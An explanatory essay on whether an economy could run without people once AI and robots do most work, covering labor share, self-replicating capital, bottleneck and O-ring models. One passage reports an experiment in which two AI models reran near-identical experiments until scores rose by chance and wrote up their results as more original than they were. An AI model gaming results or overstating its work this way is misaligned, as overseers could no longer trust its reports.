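# Could an Economy Run Without People Once AI Does Most of the Work?

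## What would it mean for an economy to run without people?

An economy is the system through which a society produces and distributes goods and services. People have always done the work and used what it produces. Since the 2010s, some economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether this has to be true. If AI and robots came to produce most goods and services, production and trade might continue with people playing a small part, or none.

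In an economy that ran without people, mines, power plants and factories would supply one another, and no person would need to work in them or buy from them. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, could do much of the buying and selling. This goes beyond the older question about automation and jobs. If machines did all the work and people lived comfortably on the proceeds, the jobs would be gone, but factories would still exist to supply people.

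### Four roles people play

People take part in an economy as workers, buyers and owners, and as the ones who make decisions, oversee activity and enforce the rules. Managers, investors, regulators, judges and voters all have a part in that last role. One person usually fills several roles at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep it available, mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay for it mainly because she too is paid for her work.

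People fill all of these roles today, but they could lose any one of them and keep the others. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an openly speculative essay, the blogger Scott Alexander removes people in stages from the business of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, an inventor designs the batteries out of faith in technology, workers build them to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. Each replacement makes sense for a company seeking profit. People no longer work at the company or manage it, but they still own it and buy the cars that use its batteries. In two more steps, an algorithm-run investment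 fund becomes the owner, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials instead of into family cars.

People could also lose these roles in a different order. If they stop working but remain owners, machines make everything and households live on dividends, but what the factories make still depends on what people choose to buy. If people also stop being owners and receive a monthly government payment instead, they can shop as before, and daily life might look the same. The difference is in what they can fall back on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the economist Alex Imas worried that people who depend on a check are at the mercy of whoever holds office, whereas a shareholder has a property right. *Economics in the Age of AI* (Ikeuchi, 2026) raises the related concern that even with a guaranteed income for all, those who control the machines may still have more power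 than those who merely have access to them.

People's role as buyers can shrink while they still have jobs. If nearly all new output were data centers, mines and power stations, the builders would still spend their wages on groceries, but household shopping would determine very little of what the economy made. People can also delegate their buying. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Such an agent would choose how to spend her money and might misunderstand what she wants.

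Oversight might even be the first role people lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.) As the gap widens, firms start to profit from deploying systems that nobody has verified. Their shareholders would still collect dividends and their customers would still buy, but no one would really be supervising the economy. The reverse could also happen, with a state keeping the legal power to inspect and close factories long after the last worker had left them.

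### Output, income and prices

A few terms make these cases more exact. Output is everything an economy produces in a period, and gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of it. Economists treat output, *Y*, as the result of combining capital, *K*, with labor, *L*, at some level of technology, *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

Here *F* is a production function, a rule that gives the output from each mix of capital and labor. Capital means produced equipment used in production. It traditionally meant buildings and machine tools, but here it also includes computers, robots and AI systems in operation.

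Households consume part of the output, the government uses part, and firms invest the rest by adding equipment or replacing what has worn out. What buyers pay for this output becomes income, either as wages or as a return to owners. The labor share is the fraction of all income that goes to wages. The remainder is the capital share, which here includes the return on land and other natural resources.

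In an economy with 100 dollars of output and the proportions that Kulveit and colleagues give for the United States, workers receive about 60 dollars and owners 40. Households consume about 70 dollars, which leaves 30 for investment and government spending, ignoring foreign trade. In a fully automated economy with human shareholders, the labor share could be zero and households could still consume the same 70 dollars, paid for with dividends.

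In a machine-only economy, machines both produce the output and use it, so no human workers or buyers are needed. Wages and household consumption could both be zero, and the whole 100 dollars could go into more machines, mines and power plants. GDP leaves out what firms use up to make other things, such as the electricity that runs a factory, so nearly all the measured output would be investment. The economy could still have human owners on paper, including ones who reinvested all their profits.

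The labor share stayed surprisingly close to 60 percent for most of the industrial era, even as machines took over so much work, but lately it has looked less steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent for US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That series leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, so it isn't exactly comparable to the 60 percent for the whole economy. Imas also mentions research that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant. AI can hardly explain a decline that began decades ago. The newspaper Daily Sabah, in *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026), attributed it to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, with automation a more recent influence.

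The labor share can fall without wages falling. If total wages stayed at 60 dollars while output grew from 100 dollars to 6,000, the labor share would drop from 60 percent to 1 percent, but no worker would have to be poorer.

The economist Anton Korinek argues in a research summary, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), that labor came to earn so much because it became scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. Population could grow until it pressed against the food supply, and an extra worker was not worth much. Once factories and machines could multiply, workers became the scarce input. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies grew about twentyfold. AI and robots that could do any human job would make labor reproducible too, as machines already are. Korinek adds that work is also most people's main source of income and takes up most of their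 time, so losing it would affect much more than production.

Prices let people respond to scarcity without knowing its cause. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users all over the world then economize on tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know which of the two things happened. Land, energy and rare metals would remain limited under full automation, as Ikeuchi points out, so any economy would still need some way to decide who gets them.

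For a household, relative prices matter more than the general price level. Korinek thinks that computers, robots and human labor may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. If wages fell by 90 percent while food prices fell by half, a worker could buy only a fifth as much food as before.

### Markets that people cannot follow

A market is human-legible if people can understand its prices, contracts and participants well enough to act in it and correct it. The standard for understanding should not be too high, since Hayek's tin users knew very little about the world market for tin. A purchasing manager who sees the price of tin double can look for another supplier, dispute the contract, or complain to a regulator about a cartel.

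People might no longer understand how a market works, even though buying, selling and property all still existed. AI agents might settle thousands of contracts in the time a person takes to read one. Ikeuchi suggests that these agents might trade on signals covering quality, delivery time, congestion and environmental impact, where people now rely on a single price. Hadfield and Koh write that the goals of today's AI agents are opaque, so a person might not know what the other party to a deal was trying to achieve.

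An economy without markets is a different case, in which a planner or a single vast organization allocates resources by instruction. Companies already do this internally. A carmaker's managers, for example, usually decide which of its plants gets the next load of steel rather than holding an auction. Hayek thought a whole economy could not work this way, because the knowledge it depends on is scattered among millions of people and much of it never reaches a central office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens this objection, since it can turn local know-how into data and process far more of it than human planners could. An economy without markets could still be legible if its planner published a plan that anyone could read, and an economy with markets could be too confusing for anyone to understand.

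### Possible, likely and desirable

Whether a machine-only economy is possible depends on technology and economic logic, and whether it is likely depends on costs, competition and politics. Neither answer settles whether it would be good, which depends on what one values.

Korinek keeps possibility and desirability apart in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). An economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" is perfectly possible, he says, and then he adds that he does not think it is what people want. (He had earlier presented a model, in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), in which machines absorb output alongside people.)

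Alexander can picture a steel company and a mining-robot company that trade only with each other and expand without end, but he doubts this will happen. He sees no reason for anyone to finance such a loop on purpose, so it would have to form by accident. He also suspects that AI would become superintelligent too suddenly for a whole economy to develop around it. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried. They expect competition to push the economy in this direction without anyone intending it, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that don't.

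We cannot judge from growth figures whether an economy that runs without people would be good, because GDP measures production whether or not the outcome is worth having. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that repairing the damage from a cyberattack may add to GDP, while unpaid care barely counts toward it.

An economy that didn't need people wouldn't necessarily leave them poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people stay wealthy through shares or public payments but lose their influence over what the economy does. In a harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs despite apparent plenty. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, though a reader who cares mostly about material comfort may disagree.

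### Five conditions

For people to drop out of the economy altogether, five things would have to hold.

1. Machines can reproduce themselves. This requires a closed production loop: a set of machines that can make every input needed to make more of themselves, with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain. A robot factory that depends on human miners or repair crews falls short, and those people keep their place as workers.

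2. People add less than they cost. It is not enough for machines to be better at every job. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a worse producer can still be the cheaper one once you count what the better producer would have to give up to do the same task. But as Korinek points out in *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, the theory shows only that both sides can gain from trade. It does not guarantee that people could live on what they earned. The cost of a worker also includes the trouble of fitting a slow human into a fast production line.

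3. Output finds a use without wages. Workers are also customers, and a common objection is that mass automation would destroy the demand it relies on. Something else, such as investment or spending by owners, would have to take the place of what households now buy out of their wages.

4. Coordination works without human understanding. Machines would have to agree on prices or plans, keep their contracts, catch fraud and repair their own mistakes, with no person able to follow the details.

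5. Neither taste, ownership nor law keeps people in. Some purchases are of human-intrinsic goods, where the buyer values the fact that a person provides them, as with a live concert. Shareholders can demand dividends and spend them. Governments can require a human doctor or judge, or a human signature on a contract.

Whether a machine-only economy is possible at all depends on whether machines can reproduce themselves, whether their output has a use and whether their activity can be coordinated. Whether one would come about depends more on the cost of human labor and on how strongly taste, ownership and law keep people involved. If only some of these conditions were met, people would keep a partial role. For example, if every condition except the one on ownership held, people might never work again but still receive the profits.

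## Could machines make everything needed to make more machines?

Machines have helped make other machines since the early days of industry, but people have always worked somewhere in the supply chain. In a closed production loop, machines would do that work too.

### Why workers limit growth today

In a workshop with ten people and ten lathes, an eleventh lathe adds little because nobody is free to run it. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when they work roughly like this, with output depending mostly on whichever is scarcer, and gross substitutes when enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one, where a 1 percent rise in the cost of labor relative to machines leads firms to use 1 percent less labor relative to machines.

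In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Philip Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at one or below. Firms can keep adding machines, but the workforce grows slowly or not at all. Lasting growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year in developed countries. Trammell and Korinek ask when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth by itself.

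### Capital that builds capital

Trammell gives a simple equation for this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026):

*K*(*t*+1) − *K*(*t*) = *sAK*(*t*) − *dK*(*t*)

*K*(*t*) is the amount of capital in year *t*, which we can think of as a number of robots. *A* is how many robots one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else. *s* is the share of the robots' time spent building more robots, and *d* is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. The left side is the change in the number of robots from one year to the next.

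Suppose 1,000 robots can each build one robot a year. Half of them build robots, and 10 percent wear out each year. After a year, 500 robots have been added and 100 have worn out, leaving 1,400. A year later there are 1,960. The growth rate is *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of robots that build robots, *A* is the number each can build in a year, and *d* is the share that wear out each year. Here the rate is 40 percent, however many robots there are. The equation has no term for labor, so a country with ten workers could build up its capital as fast as one with ten million.

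This economy can still include people. In Trammell's model, the robots that are not building other robots help produce what people consume, and human workers may help too. If *s* were 1, all capital would go into making more capital and none would serve consumers, as in a machine-only economy.

Trammell and Korinek also derive what happens to income when machines can do any job. In the simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and output is just the sum of what each produces:

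*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

*B* is the productivity of a worker, and the labor share is *BL* divided by the whole sum. Suppose workers produce 60 dollars of output and machines 40. If the machines' output then grows by 40 percent a year, it passes 1,150 dollars after ten years, and the labor share falls from 60 percent to about 5. If engineers also keep raising *A*, growth speeds up, so the number of robots might double one year and triple the next.

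Rapid growth and a vanishing labor share usually go together in these models, but Trammell and Korinek describe an exception. Machines might be able to replicate themselves while people were still needed to produce consumer goods. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, each input earns a fixed share of the proceeds, however much of it there is. If labor's share of consumer goods were two thirds, a 30 percent rise in capital would raise consumption by only about 9 percent, and workers would still earn two thirds of what consumers spent. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies so heavily on that one function. Still, it means that machines able to replicate themselves would not be enough to put everyone out of work.

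Even expensive robots could be worth building. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a firm can buy ordinary equipment, which makes workers more productive, or robots, which replace them. As equipment accumulates, wages rise and each additional piece of equipment becomes less useful, until a robot is the better purchase. If equipment earns a third of income, this happens once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that can do one worker's job. If that robot costs $1 million, firms would start buying robots once they had more than $500,000 of equipment per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This could take a very long time, and it assumes that wages keep rising until then.

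### Goods made only from goods

Trammell's equation treats all capital as one thing, but a robot needs steel, chips and power, and each of these needs other things. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, first published in German in 1937), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such an economy could grow. Goods in his model are made mainly from one another, and production can be circular, with one good helping to make a second that helps to make the first. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) explains that the model consists only of processes that turn some goods into others, with no separate producers and consumers, and that in balanced growth the whole economy expands at a constant rate.

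Von Neumann's model economy has human workers, but he treats their food as one more input, like fuel for an engine, and assumes there will always be enough workers. The arithmetic is the same if machines replace them.

Here is an invented economy with two goods, robots and energy:

| To make | Robots used up | Energy used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 unit of energy | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose an economy starts with 100 robots and 316 units of energy, and both grow by the same factor, *g*, in a year. Making 100*g* robots and 316*g* units of energy uses up 20*g* + 31.6*g* = 51.6*g* robots. There are 100 robots to use, so *g* is 100 divided by 51.6, or about 1.94. Production also uses up 163.2*g* units of energy, and 316 divided by 163.2 is again about 1.94. No other mix would let both goods keep growing faster. At this rate, there would be roughly 740 times as many robots after ten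 years.

A closed loop can shrink. If all four numbers in the table were twice as large, *g* would be about 0.97. The machines would need no human help, but there would be slightly fewer of them each year. The same happens in Trammell's equation if *sA* is smaller than *d*, because robots then wear out faster than other robots can replace them.

If it also takes one hour of human labor to make each robot in the original table, and 1,000 hours are available each year, the first three years don't change. The number of robots still rises from 100 to 194, 375 and 727. In the fourth year it would reach 1,408, but there is only enough labor to make 1,000, and that limit applies every year afterward. Energy production can keep growing for a while if the spare robots work in power plants, but it uses up robots too, so it can't go above 8,000 units a year.

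That hour of labor is a weak link, a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot easily make up for it. Even a very small amount of such labor limits output. If engineers cut the hour to 36 seconds, the ceiling would rise from 1,000 robots to 100,000, but an economy growing this fast would reach the new ceiling only seven years after the old one. To sustain that growth, engineers would have to cut the labor needed per robot almost in half every year. A fully closed loop could grow without further inventions for as long as the energy and materials lasted.

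### How closed are supply chains today?

Trammell has pointed out that nothing has yet been completely automated if you count the whole supply chain. A factory with no workers on its floor still buys parts from companies that employ people.

He measures this with the network-adjusted capital share, the part of a good's price that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, he explains it with made-up numbers for a $5 cup of coffee. One dollar goes to the café's workers and one to its owners. The other three go to suppliers of goods such as beans, cups and electricity. Part of the money for the beans pays farm workers, part goes to the farm's owners, and part pays for a tractor, whose manufacturer also has workers, owners and suppliers. Leaving taxes aside, every cent eventually reaches someone as wages or as income from capital. If half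 of the three dollars ended up with owners, capital would receive $2.50 in total, and the coffee's network-adjusted capital share would be 50 percent.

Nobody has to trace all these payments by hand. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, and the rest is algebra. Say a robot maker spends 10 cents of each dollar of sales on wages and 50 on parts, and its owners get the other 40. The parts maker spends 40 cents on wages and 20 on robots, and its owners also get 40. If *r* and *p* are the network-adjusted capital shares of robots and parts, then:

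*r* = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

*p* = 0.4 + 0.2*r*

The solution is about 0.67 for robots and 0.53 for parts. About a third of a robot's price therefore ends up as wages, even though the robot factory's own wages are only a tenth of its sales.

Trammell finds that the network-adjusted capital share for US computers and electronics is around 50 percent and has been very stable. The share for semiconductors alone is also about half, though the detailed figures are published only every five years and are always out of date. In their review, Trammell and Korinek mention similar work on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, which has found little sign of growth driven by self-replicating capital.

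Trammell told Epoch AI that if the share for some good reached 100 percent, its production would continue even if everyone on Earth died. He worries that a government with self-replicating armed drones might no longer need its population's support to stay in power.

The measure is only a rough guide to how much machines can do. Profits count as income from capital, so a chip company with few competitors can have a high share without having automated much. Firms in a supply chain may also still pay people to do work that machines could already do, because nobody has installed the machines. Trammell looked only at the United States, and he notes that Japan has automated more in many sectors, so American firms might be able to catch up quickly. If AI took over research long before it took over factories, the share might stay flat until shortly before machines could make everything needed to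 make more machines, and so give little warning.

Some companies are automating longer stretches of production. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026), the startup Atomic Machines has linked 13 automated machines that turn design files into tiny devices made of several materials. Its first product is an electrical relay, designed with AI's help and meant for the power systems of AI data centers. But a closed loop would also have to produce the 13 machines, the metals they shape and the electricity that powers them, all of which now come from outside.

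### Land, energy and materials

Even machines that can make everything needed to build more machines require land and raw materials. In the robot economy above, energy is made using only robots and energy, without sunlight, fuel or land. If any of these is in fixed supply, more machines have to share the same amount, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before.

Trammell and Korinek ask how much this would slow things down. In their main case, land and other natural resources earn a fixed share of income, which they put at 5 percent as an upper figure for today. Copying machines would then no longer be enough for lasting growth, and technology would have to keep improving. But each improvement would go much further than it does now. The long-run growth rate in this model is

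*g* = *a* / (1 − *α*)

where *a* is the rate at which technology improves and *α* is the share of income that goes to inputs an economy can accumulate. With capital at 33 percent of income, technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines replaced all labor, their share would rise to 95 percent, and the same 1 percent would give growth of 20 percent.

If nothing can easily replace natural resources, their share of income would rise toward 100 percent, and output could grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to get more out of the same resources. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this to happen soon. They note that estimates of how well other inputs can replace energy are often low over short periods but much higher over long ones. Rare-earth metals exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy it should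 be possible to keep extracting them.

They also point out that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would take nearly 290 years to match all of that sunlight. At 30 percent growth it would take a little over 32 years, and the robot economy in the example, which almost doubles every year, would need only 13. Physical limits that hardly matter to today's economy could become pressing within a few decades of machines making everything needed to make more machines. People would then be competing with machines for land and energy.

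### New ideas

Nobody invents anything in the robot economy, so it grows by copying what it already has until it runs short of something. Growing further would then take new ideas, and engineers would need many more of them before machines could make everything needed to make more machines. So if machines had to manage entirely without people, they would eventually have to do research too.

Trammell and Korinek consider a case where AI automates research but not production. In their standard model, more researchers mean faster progress, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. They cite an estimate that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as the technology it produces. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would then improve by about 0.33 percent a year in the long run. Automating research would raise this to only 0.5 percent, and growth would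 still slow toward zero if the population stayed constant, because workers would have to build the computers that the AI researchers ran on.

Progress could still surge in the meantime. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge might speed up the invention of machines that could take over production as well.

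If machines did both research and production, more output would fund more research, which would raise output again. In the same model, growth then becomes hyperbolic, meaning output would reach infinity on a finite date. No real economy could do this, and Trammell and Korinek think natural resources would probably slow growth eventually, but only after a substantial period of acceleration. They also describe models in which automating research might not speed up growth at all. If inventions arrived too quickly, each would be obsolete before its inventor could profit from it, and firms would stop funding them.

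Estimates differ on how strongly AI research could speed itself up. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates for software and computer chips which imply that progress in those fields could accelerate without help from the rest of the economy, though these estimates don't account for what each field borrows from others. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

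All of this assumes that AI can come up with good research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of data. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. It had to propose ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. The researchers compared the outcome with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that method.

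On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. But its technique made training much slower, and after adjusting for this and excluding gains made outside the rules, the figure was 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the results sound more original than they were. Misleading write-ups are a serious problem for a research system with no people in it.

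Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult as well as having one. But this was a single task, and it was hard because the models had to match an idea that had already worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers would presumably have failed too.

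Other evidence also suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers working on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one of them said OpenAI's coding agent had identified key insights, and another said his own main idea started working well only after the agent suggested a change.

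In a much larger trial, 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes that people set, and each typically led one study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents' papers scored higher than human papers on rigor and clarity. But only 20 percent of the AI papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers.

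AI has produced important new results where answers are easy to check. Naam mentions OpenAI's AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AI Central, a system called ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on its own and discovered 105 new designs for part of a language model. A program could score each design, so the system could try one after another without waiting for a person to judge them.

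Mining and manufacturing research is slower to check. A new way to refine ore has to be tried on real ore, and it may take years to find out how long a new bearing lasts. Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that practical experience of this kind will become the scarce input once AI can do the rest of research. In that case, even a vast number of AI researchers could not improve the machines much faster than mines and factories produced new information.

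## Would keeping people in the loop hold production back?

A closed production loop would let machines keep producing without people. Some economists and AI researchers also argue that machines would produce more without people, because a step that needs a person can slow down all the steps around it.

In Korinek's account, land was once the main limit on the economy and labor is now, so AI that made labor reproducible would remove that limit. His research summary *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes scenarios he developed with Donghyun Suh. If AI automates tasks as gradually as past technologies did, growth stays steady and wages rise. If AI masters all human cognitive work in 5 or 20 years, output grows more than tenfold and wages collapse.

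These scenarios don't show how much a few remaining workers would hold back an otherwise automated economy. That depends on whether extra machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

### Weak links

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and only a person can do half of it. If a machine does the other half and becomes ten times as fast, its share falls from 50 hours to 5, but the person still needs 50. The project then takes 55 hours instead of 100, which is about 1.82 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine could only double the project's speed.

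The same arithmetic works for output:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*M* + 0.5/*H*)

*M* is how much of the machine's task gets done, *H* is how much of the person's task gets done, and *Y* is output. If *H* stays at 1, raising *M* from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 1.82. Raising *M* to 100 lifts output to 1.98, and output can't exceed 2 however large *M* gets. If a second machine took over the person's task, *H* could rise too, and output would no longer have a ceiling. With both *M* and *H* at 10, output would be 10.

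This is a special case of a formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply to the US economy. For a list of separate tasks, it looks like this:

*Y* = *Z* × (*α*₁*Y*₁^*r* + *α*₂*Y*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are how much of each task gets done, the *α*s reflect how important each task is, and *Z* is overall productivity. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution among tasks. When *σ* is 0.5, *r* is −1, and two equally important tasks give the simpler formula above. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

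When *σ* is below one, every task is a weak link, because even unlimited amounts of all the others give only limited output. As *σ* approaches zero, output depends only on the slowest task, much as the hour of labor capped the robot economy at 1,000 new robots a year. But if *σ* were 2, more of one task could make up for a shortage of another. Raising *M* to 100 would lift output to about 30, even with *H* still at 1.

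So the bottleneck argument holds only if *σ* is below one, which Jones and Tonetti assume. They mention an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labor, a related but different quantity.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use their model to estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti put the difference at 5 percentage points a year or more, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over 20 years.

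They also estimate that nearly all growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines improving at their historical rate. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that does not come from using more capital and labor.) Machines would have become far better at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held output back.

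In their simulations, automating the remaining tasks speeds up growth very slowly rather than making it explode. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher by 2060.

The very long run depends on whether people keep any of the tasks. If machines eventually take over all of them, the capital share rises to 100 percent and income becomes infinite in finite time. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, the labor share rises to 100 percent instead, and growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve. For the first 75 years, output per person is very similar in both cases, so people living then could hardly tell from the growth figures which outcome to expect.

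Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks machines did at different dates, and they say their results could change when they improve these estimates. They also based their simulations on past automation, in which machines took over tasks a few at a time. A technology that could learn many of the remaining tasks at once might not follow the same path.

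### Valuable until replaced

The simple formula can also show what happens to the worker. Suppose that competition forces firms to pay a person what a little more of her work would add to output. Her own work stays at 1 throughout:

| Machine's work, *M* | Output | The person's pay | Output if a second, equally fast machine did her task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 10 |
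| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 100 |

As the machine's work, *M*, rises from 1 to 10, her pay more than triples, though she is no better at her job. Her share of income rises from 50 percent to 91 percent, and then to 99 percent when *M* reaches 100. An economist who expects people to keep doing some tasks can therefore argue that automation will make people more valuable.

But the reward for replacing her also grows. Replacing her with a second machine would add nothing to output when *M* is 1, about 8 when *M* is 10, and about 98 when *M* is 100. The firm would also save her wages, which are higher than ever. People who disagree about whether automation will help workers may accept the same model and the same value of *σ*, and disagree only about whether a machine can learn the last task.

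*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives one reason to think that machines might catch up. In its model, machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks complement one another, firms direct extra capital to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold production back. If this continues until machines can do everything, production comes to depend entirely on capital. However, a task may be hard to automate for reasons that more data would not fix, such as a need for trust or a law requiring a person to do it.

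### The O-ring model

A weak link can also spoil the quality of a product. In 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on board was working. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* how the economist Michael Kremer turned this into a theory of production in 1993. If each step has to go well for the product to be worth anything, the qualities of the steps multiply, so small differences between workers compound.

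*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer has ten hours to divide between the research and the argument for a case, and the quality of each is the number of hours she spends on it divided by ten. If she spends five hours on each, the quality of the case is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the research at the same quality of 0.5, she can spend all ten hours on the argument, which raises its quality to 1. The quality of the case then doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the machine is no better at research than she was.

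Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, labor income can rise when machines take over only part of a job. They conclude that common measures of job exposure to AI, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI would displace.

In the model, a firm might also have reason to refuse a free machine. If the machine did the research at a quality of 0.2, the quality of the whole case would be 0.2 no matter how good the argument was, and the lawyer could do better alone.

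Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects this to a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans agrees that this can happen and that the last tenth can become a better job, but he adds that it can also become a smaller job for fewer people, especially if lower prices don't bring in many more customers. He finds wages harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker, even though she may be contributing more than ever.

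### When the person is the faulty part

In their June 2026 conversation, Patel and Trammell applied the O-ring model in reverse. Patel suggested that once AI is advanced enough, firms will organize whole production processes around it. The AI systems might think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form that no person can read. Even if hiring a person otherwise made sense, fitting her into such a process would be costly and risky. Trammell agreed. Just as a firm today may decline to automate nine tenths of a job because AI would do it worse than a person, it may one day decline to give a person the last tenth because she would lower the speed or quality of everything else.

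Suppose a process has ten steps, and machines get each one right 99.9 percent of the time. The whole process then works 99.0 percent of the time. If a person takes over one step and gets it right 97 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 96.1 percent, and almost four times as many products fail. If a good product is worth $1,000 and a faulty one nothing, her errors cost the firm about $29 per product, before wages. A firm with a machine that could do the step for less than $29 would be better off using the machine, even if she worked for free. The usual argument from comparative advantage doesn't account for the losses a worker's errors cause in the rest of the process.

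The same multiplication gives firms a reason to keep workers as long as they are more reliable than AI. If people do all ten steps and get each one right 97 percent of the time, the whole process works 73.7 percent of the time. If AI that is right 90 percent of the time takes over one step, this drops to 68.4 percent.

A firm can in principle make up for slow human steps by hiring more people. If a person needs ten minutes for a step that a machine does in one second, 600 people working side by side could keep products coming at the same rate. But extra people don't help when each round of work depends on the result of the last, as it often does in design and research. Suppose a project takes 1,000 rounds, each with ten steps. If machines do every step in one second, the project takes less than three hours. If a person does one step in each round and takes ten minutes, it takes about a week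 of nonstop work.

Patel and Trammell were speculating about future production and offered no measurements. Their argument applies better to a person who carries out a step than to one who looks for mistakes. If an inspector at the end of the all-machine process caught four out of five faulty products, about 2 faulty products in every 1,000 would reach customers instead of 10.

### Steps that AI does in a row

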